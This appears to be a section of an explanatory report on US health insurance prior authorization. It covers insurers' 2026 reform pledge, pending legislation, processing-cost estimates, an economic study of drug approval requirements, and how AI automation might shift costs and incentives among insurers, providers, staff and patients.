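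In April 2026 the insurers reported progress on their pledge. Axios later wrote that they say they have cut prior authorization reviews by 11% since making it. Outsiders can't yet check the insurers' figure. The percentages that insurers publish under CMS-0057-F don't show how many requests they received. KFF's yearly counts could be used to check the claim for Medicare Advantage, but they come out long after the year they describe and don't cover commercial plans. Even if the 11% is right, patients may not notice much difference if insurers mainly dropped reviews that nearly always ended in approval.

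Regulators can't fine an insurer merely for breaking a voluntary promise. But federal officials attended the launch and warned they would regulate if the industry failed to act, which gives insurers some reason to follow through. Some of the promises, including the 90 days for new members and the electronic interfaces, are already law for Medicare Advantage.

In October 2026, Amazon, Google, Meta and other large employers made their own pledge to reform prior authorization in their self-funded plans, which cover millions of people (LaPointe, 2026, *5 major companies pledge faster, electronic prior authorizations*). Neither CMS-0057-F nor most state laws apply to these plans, so a pledge could make more difference here than in Medicare Advantage. The pledge is voluntary, but employers could write deadlines and a rule on human review into their contracts with the companies that run their plans,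 which would make the pledge enforceable, at least by the employer.

### The bill in Congress

The Improving Seniors' Timely Access to Care Act would write electronic prior authorization for Medicare Advantage into law, require more public data, and support real-time decisions for services that insurers routinely approve. The House passed an earlier version in 2022. That version stalled in the Senate after the Congressional Budget Office estimated that it would cost about $16 billion over ten years by leading people to use more care.

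CMS-0057-F has since achieved much of what the bill was meant to do. Passing the bill would still matter, because a later administration can rewrite a regulation without Congress but can't change a statute that way. The sponsors reintroduced the bill in May 2025, and it doesn't appear to have become law by early December 2026. If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January, they will have to reintroduce it.

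## Who gains and who loses when requests become cheap to process?

Cheaper requests would save providers money most directly, because they do most of the paperwork. The best figures come from the CAQH Index, a health care industry group's yearly survey of providers and insurers. The newest edition, from 2025, lists an average cost to medical providers of $8.03 for a manual transaction and $2.65 for an electronic one. These averages cover every kind of administrative transaction, from checking a patient's insurance to sending a bill. CAQH publishes current prior authorization costs only in a paid edition, and its free report gives no cost per transaction for insurers.

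Older CAQH figures put the 2012 cost of a manual prior authorization request at $18.53 for a provider and $3.95 for an insurer, according to *Rationing Medicine Through Bureaucracy* (Brot, Burn and colleagues, 2024), an economic study of approval requirements for drugs. CAQH's estimate for providers had fallen to $7.50 by 2015. Such a large drop in three years suggests that the estimates depend heavily on whom CAQH asks and which tasks they count.

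The table applies these figures to 100,000 requests a year. The time saving comes from CAQH (2026), which compares electronic requests with fax, e-mail and post.

| Saving | Per request | Per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's cost, using the average for all transactions | $5.38 | $538,000 |
| Provider's time | 15 minutes | 25,000 hours |
| Insurer's cost, if automation removed all of the 2012 figure | $3.95 | $395,000 |

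The first two rows show roughly the same saving, once in money and once in time. The provider also has to pay for the software. At an invented price of $3 per request, the provider's saving would fall from $538,000 to $238,000.

Ochsner probably wouldn't save these amounts, because it already sends requests to Humana electronically. Ochsner's AI would save time on searching the chart, which a comparison between fax and electronic messages mostly leaves out. The table probably also leaves out Humana's largest saving, which is the clinical review that an automatic approval makes unnecessary. At $50 an hour, $3.95 pays for less than five minutes of a nurse's time, so the figure can't include much of that review.

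### Care that nobody requests

Paperwork also affects how much care patients get. A physician may choose another drug to avoid completing a form, or a patient may give up when the pharmacy can't fill the prescription. The insurer doesn't record a denial in either case, because nobody sent a request.

Brot and colleagues measured the effect of approval requirements in Medicare's drug plans, where private insurers decide which drugs need approval. They studied people on low incomes who pay almost nothing for covered drugs, so price couldn't explain why some went without. When such a person's plan closes or becomes too expensive for the subsidy, Medicare generally assigns them to another plan at random unless they choose one themselves. Plans restrict different drugs. In New York in 2009, six of the nine available plans covered the cholesterol drug Lipitor, and two of those six required approval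 for it.

The economists used records up to 2015 to compare people in the same region and year, some whose plans required prior authorization for a drug and some whose plans covered it without. Because people can switch plans, the economists based the comparison on the plan Medicare had assigned each person, which 91% kept. They also accounted for each plan's restrictions on similar drugs.

Requiring approval cut the share of people who took a drug by 26.9%. About half of the lost use shifted to another drug of the same type, and the other half was not replaced by any drug. Across all drugs, the requirements saved $96 per person a year, or 3.6% of drug spending, while the paperwork cost providers and insurers about $10 combined.

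Denials probably explain only a small part of the drop. Suppose 100 people would take a drug if it needed no approval, and 73 take it when approval is required. Brot and colleagues assume that insurers reject 4% of requests, which would mean that physicians sent requests for about 76 people, insurers refused three, and the other 24 never had a request. Even if insurers rejected 15%, the highest rate the economists considered, physicians would have sent no request for about 14 of the 27 people who went without the drug.

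Some physicians presumably didn't request authorization because they knew the patient didn't meet the criteria, and AI wouldn't change that. Others wanted to avoid the work, and AI could lead them to submit requests. The study can't show how large each group is, but small costs seem to matter a lot. By its estimate, a requirement that cost about $22 per request to handle reduced use as much as charging patients $441 per prescription.

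If AI removed the paperwork for these drugs, the $10 cost would disappear, but so would part of the $96 saving. Total spending would rise if more than about a tenth of the saving disappeared. The increase wouldn't necessarily be bad, since more patients would get the drugs their physicians wanted for them.

Whether the requirements save more than patients lose depends on how much the missing drugs were worth to them, which the study does not establish. If the requirements screened out the people who valued a drug least, those people would have paid about $56 per member a year for what they lost, less than the net saving of $86. If the requirements screened out people at random, the figure is $207, more than the saving. The effect on health is even less certain, because the results are compatible with anything from a 20% fall in deaths to a 14% rise.

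The result may not carry over to scans and operations. Brot and colleagues cite a survey in which 83% of drug requests began only after the patient had run into the requirement, and they suspect that some patients never go back to their physician. A hospital usually checks for the requirement before it books an operation. It can also lose thousands of dollars if the insurer doesn't pay, whereas a physician normally earns nothing extra from a prescription. *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* describes a "small army of nurses and other staff" at hospitals whose only job is to file requests and appeal denials. Another $22 of paperwork is unlikely to deter a hospital that already employs such staff.

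Paperwork probably deters some procedures. Spinal injections fell by 15% in Medicare's 2026 trial, though some unknown part of that drop came from denials. The Congressional Budget Office's $16 billion estimate for the 2022 bill was based on a similar expectation. If easier requests led Ochsner's physicians to order more care, Humana would pay for it at first, but might later recover the money through higher premiums or reduced benefits.

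### How insurers and providers may respond

An insurer gains little from a requirement that nearly always ends in approval. Suppose an insurer spends $10 reviewing each request for a $400 scan and denies 2% of them. It saves $8 per request on average, less than the review costs, so it should drop the requirement unless the paperwork also deters enough scans. Insurers have dropped some requirements, though often because of outside pressure. Tradeoffs' *Could Health Insurance Bureaucracy Be a Good Thing?* (2023) described major insurers cutting back requirements under pressure from critics, and Humana's later cuts followed the industry's joint pledge.

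Cheap processing makes the same requirement worth keeping. If a review costs $1 instead of $10, the insurer comes out $7 ahead on each request and has a reason to add similar requirements. Insurers also have room to add them. *State Restrictions on Prior Authorization* cites an analysis of five Medicare Advantage plans in which services that required approval made up only 17% to 33% of spending under Part B, the part of Medicare that covers physicians and outpatient care.

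Brot and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which insurers required prior authorization for every drug they had covered without it. At about $22 per request, the extra paperwork cost more than the requirement saved, because so many people take these drugs. About 91% of the people who stopped taking a drug would have taken nothing in its place. If AI cut the cost of a request to a dollar or two, such a policy might save money while still leaving patients untreated. The savings would shrink, though, if AI also made requests effortless for physicians, because the requirement would then deter fewer people.

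Physicians' complaints and the threat of regulation have probably done more to deter insurers from adding requirements than insurers' own costs, which were less than a fifth of the total cost of a request in the 2012 figures. Both deterrents could weaken if requests took no effort. No insurer seems to have publicly linked a new requirement to cheaper processing, and adding many would conflict with the industry's pledge. The nearest example is Medicare's 2026 trial, where most of the requirements were new.

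Providers and insurers could also use AI against each other. In 2024, patients and providers appealed about 470,000 of the 4.1 million denials in Medicare Advantage. If software wrote appeals in seconds and providers contested half of all denials, insurers would have about 2 million appeals to review, more than four times the 2024 number. They would probably want their own AI to keep up. They would reverse a smaller share of the denials appealed, because the additional appeals would include weaker cases.

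Requests would also become less informative. Brot and colleagues argue that a physician's willingness to do the paperwork is a sign that the patient needs the drug. If software can fill in every form equally well, an insurer loses that sign and may ask for stronger evidence, such as scan images instead of the scan report.

More than half of insurers and a quarter of providers already use AI for some purpose, according to CAQH. AJMC (2026), a managed care journal, reports that providers' use has grown by an average of almost 40% since 2024, and that the industry uses AI mostly for time-consuming paperwork, including prior authorization. Hughes reports that R1, the billing company that agreed to buy Humata, also wants to automate claims. There is no direct evidence yet of providers and insurers using AI against each other in prior authorization disputes.

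The pilot may turn out to be a shared workflow, which could avoid much of this because the insurer and the hospital would use the same criteria and the same chart. They might then disagree over the bill instead, for instance over whether the hospital used the right code.

### Clerks, nurses and physician reviewers

The table shows which tasks are likely to shrink and which to remain, based on the steps that software can take over rather than on employers' reports.

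| Staff | Likely to shrink | Likely to remain |
|---|---|---|
| Authorization clerks | Looking up requirements, retyping charts into portals, checking progress | Getting records from other clinics, correcting codes |
| Providers' nurses | Searching charts for evidence | Settling unclear facts, preparing appeals |
| Insurers' nurses | First reading of clear requests | Incomplete files, checking samples of automatic approvals |
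| Insurers' physicians | Very little, since nurses already approve clear cases | Denials, appeals, calls with the ordering physician |

The physicians who review requests for insurers could even have more work if lower processing costs lead providers to send more requests or appeal more often. Clerks and nurses would face harder cases on average, because the software would handle the easy ones.

Neither Humana nor Ochsner appears to have reported that automation changed how many people it employs. The closest figure is Latent's 96% rise in drug requests handled per employee. Ochsner could have used that extra capacity to clear a backlog, work on denials, or manage with fewer staff, but the figure doesn't show which.

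The 25,000 hours in the earlier example don't translate directly into a number of jobs either. A receptionist who files six requests a day and saves 15 minutes on each gains an hour and a half, but the practice still needs someone at the front desk all day.

### Patients and smaller practices

Patients benefit from faster approval only if waiting for approval delays their treatment. Getting an answer in seconds instead of five days makes no difference to a patient whose surgeon has no free operating time for six weeks, but it makes a big difference to someone who is ready to leave hospital and needs a place in a rehabilitation facility. Patients whose physicians would otherwise not have sent a request could benefit most, but figures for waiting times won't include that benefit.

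Brot and colleagues found that approval requirements reduced drug use more among older and non-white patients than among others. These patients might therefore gain more from automation, but only if their physicians had the software. If their physicians didn't have it, automation could widen the gap.

Only 20% of providers were developing the new FHIR connections for prior authorization, according to CAQH, and 46% of medical providers named limited FHIR expertise as a top obstacle. These figures don't separate small practices from hospitals, but a practice with three physicians is unlikely to employ anyone who knows FHIR, so it depends on its health record vendor.

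A practice's choice of software supplier may therefore matter more than its size. A small practice on athenahealth's network may be able to automate its requests to Humana sooner than a hospital with older software. The first users of Epic's instant checks included Denver Health, which runs the city's public hospital, as well as large private systems such as Ochsner (Hughes, 2026, *Epic debuts instant prior authorization checks at 4 health systems*).

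Practices that still send faxes have the most time to save. At the AMA's average of 40 requests per physician per week, saving 15 minutes on each would free 10 hours a week for each physician. Without the software, these practices could end up worse off than they are now if insurers add requirements because large health systems can meet them in seconds. Staff would have to handle each new request by hand, and their patients would wait longer than Ochsner's for the same care.

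### Abolishing requirements instead of automating them

A requirement that patients nearly always meet could be unnecessary. Automating it means paying for software, connections and testing, usually to reach an approval the patient would have received anyway. Abolishing it costs less and removes the risk that the software misses a fact in the chart.

Garden-Monheit and Freer (2026) go much further and propose a federal ban. They wrote their brief, *Ban Prior Authorization*, for the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns against corporate concentration. They object that insurers profit from denying the requests they decide on. They would allow advance approval only in rare cases where the decision-maker has no such conflict of interest, and would prohibit denials by AI. They also cite a poll in which 71% of voters, including most Democrats and most Republicans, supported a law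 banning private insurers from using prior authorization.

Garden-Monheit and Freer estimate that prior authorization takes the equivalent of 99,290 clinicians working full-time and costs up to $32.7 billion a year. The upper figure is about $329,000 per clinician, so it seems to be based on roughly a physician's pay for all of that time, although office staff do much of the work.

CAQH estimates that the country could still save $461 million by sending medical requests electronically, which is about 1.4% of the estimated $32.7 billion cost. Even if the true cost were only a tenth of $32.7 billion, it would be far more than that saving. The two estimates count different things, but the gap suggests that most of the burden isn't in sending the request. To make much difference, AI would have to reduce the time people spend finding evidence and arguing with insurers.

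Insurers reply that prior authorization keeps care safe, evidence-based and affordable, and that it reduces the risk of surprise bills. They could add that a high approval rate leaves out the requests physicians never sent. On this view, Humana approves 94% of requests partly because physicians have learned what it won't pay for, and abolishing a requirement would bring the unsuitable orders back. The drug study supports this argument, since the requirements it examined saved almost ten times what the paperwork cost. Economists have made the argument more openly than insurers, perhaps because an insurer would have to admit that the hassle is useful to it.

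This defence is hard to combine with touchless approval. If the hassle is what stops unsuitable care, AI that removes the hassle also removes the benefit. But if physicians hold back because they know the insurer will check the criteria, AI can keep the benefit with much less work. Brot and colleagues cite research on physical therapy that suggests the benefit comes mostly from the monitoring rather than the hassle. If that also holds for scans and surgery, automation makes sense for services that physicians would otherwise often order for the wrong patients. For services they rarely order wrongly, Humana could save more work by dropping the requirement or giving more providers gold cards.
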